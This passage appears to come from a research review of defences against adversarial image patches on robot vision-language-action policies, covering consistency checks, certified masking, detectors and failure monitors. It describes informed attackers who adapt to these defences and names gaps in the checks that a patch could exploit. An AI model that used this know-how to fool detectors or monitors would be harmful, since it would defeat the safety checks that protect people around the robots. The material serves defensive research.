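Run-time defences leave the weights unchanged and inspect or alter the input during a run. Wang and colleagues, who studied attackers that see only the first frames, found that two simple filters, JPEG compression and blurring, did not suppress their patch.

A different team, Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, uses sensors that a patch cannot affect. The arm's joint readings and the camera's calibration determine where the arm should appear in the image. The program then compares the features of each image region with typical features of the arm and of the background, and converts the result into weights $q_k$ that add up to 1. The mismatch is

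$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k q_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from region $k$ to the nearest place where the arm should be. If 10% of the weight falls on a patch 50 pixels from the arm and the rest on the arm itself, $D$ is about 16 pixels. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program hides the regions that contribute most to it, while sparing the arm, until $D$ is low enough or it has hidden as much as it may.

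This defence raised OpenVLA's average success rate under the UADA patch attack from 0% to 64%. Without a patch, the rate was 68% with or without the defence. A physical arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. The team does not report physical trials of the defence without a patch.

They also tested two informed attackers on OpenVLA and the Spatial suite. One tried to preserve the arm's features, and the other included $D$ in the attack's loss. As the first preserved more of the features and the second became harder to detect, their patches weakened until they did little more harm than random noise. But both attackers started from UADA's loss, and the researchers acknowledge that a different loss could exploit a gap in the check, because a patch that changes where the policy sees the bowl but not where it sees the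 arm would pass.

The study also adds evidence that policies can mistake something else for their own arm. When the team inserted a second, natural-looking robot arm into the images, OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4% and π0's from 92% to 45%. Inserting an equally large object that is not an arm would be a useful control.

### Masking with a guarantee

Testing a defence against particular attacks cannot show that it will withstand a better one. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, therefore aim for a guarantee that holds for any patch up to a certain size. Their program has a set of masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. It applies one mask and computes the action, then recomputes the action with each mask in the set added in turn as a second one. If the action stays nearly the same every time, the robot executes it. One of the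 second masks must have hidden the patch, so the action is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

The guarantee is only that each action agrees with a patch-free prediction, so the robot can still fail at the task. The guarantee also fails if the patch takes up more of the image than the size limit allows. A sheet on the table could do this just before the grasp, when the wrist camera is close. The checks are also slow. With 64 masks, each decision takes at least 66 runs of the model, and more than 4,000 if every first mask fails at its last check.

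An attacker who knows the defence cannot make a bad action pass within these limits, but can still try to make the checks fail. When the checks failed in the tests, the robot continued with the most consistent action found, without a guarantee. In simulation with patches, π0.5 completed 90.75% of runs, and 76.5% were both successful and guaranteed throughout. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with a patch and 6 of 10 with the defence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 3 of those 6 runs had a guarantee throughout.

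The main results omit the success rate when the defence is on and no patch is present. The calibration also allows up to half of ordinary runs to fail a check at some point, which would matter if the robot had to stop after each failed check.

Other methods use the policy's internal signals to find the patch. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) identifies an internal feature that becomes active when a patch is present, and suppresses it only when a detector reports an attack. *RECLAIM* (2026) looks for image regions outside the arm that persistently attract attention, then tries local repairs and compares how the policy responds. Its success rates under four attacks ranged from 38% to 55%. The critical test for both methods is a patch optimised to deceive the detector as well as the policy.

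### Monitoring for failure

A failure monitor watches for signs that a run is going wrong, whatever the cause, and can stop the arm. It could therefore catch failures that patch detectors are not designed for, such as a slipping grasp. Chen, Cao and Shou mention several such monitors but do not test them, so their study does not show how they affect normal runs or how well they work against an informed attacker.

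Even rare false alarms add up. If a monitor checks 200 times per run, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it interrupts 18% of normal runs, assuming the checks are independent. A monitor that uses the same camera as the policy may also be vulnerable to the same patch.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm early. After two seconds of exposure to Wu and colleagues' patch, the arm usually could not finish its task even when given clean images again. A monitor that takes that long to react would therefore also need a way to return the arm to a position from which the policy can continue.
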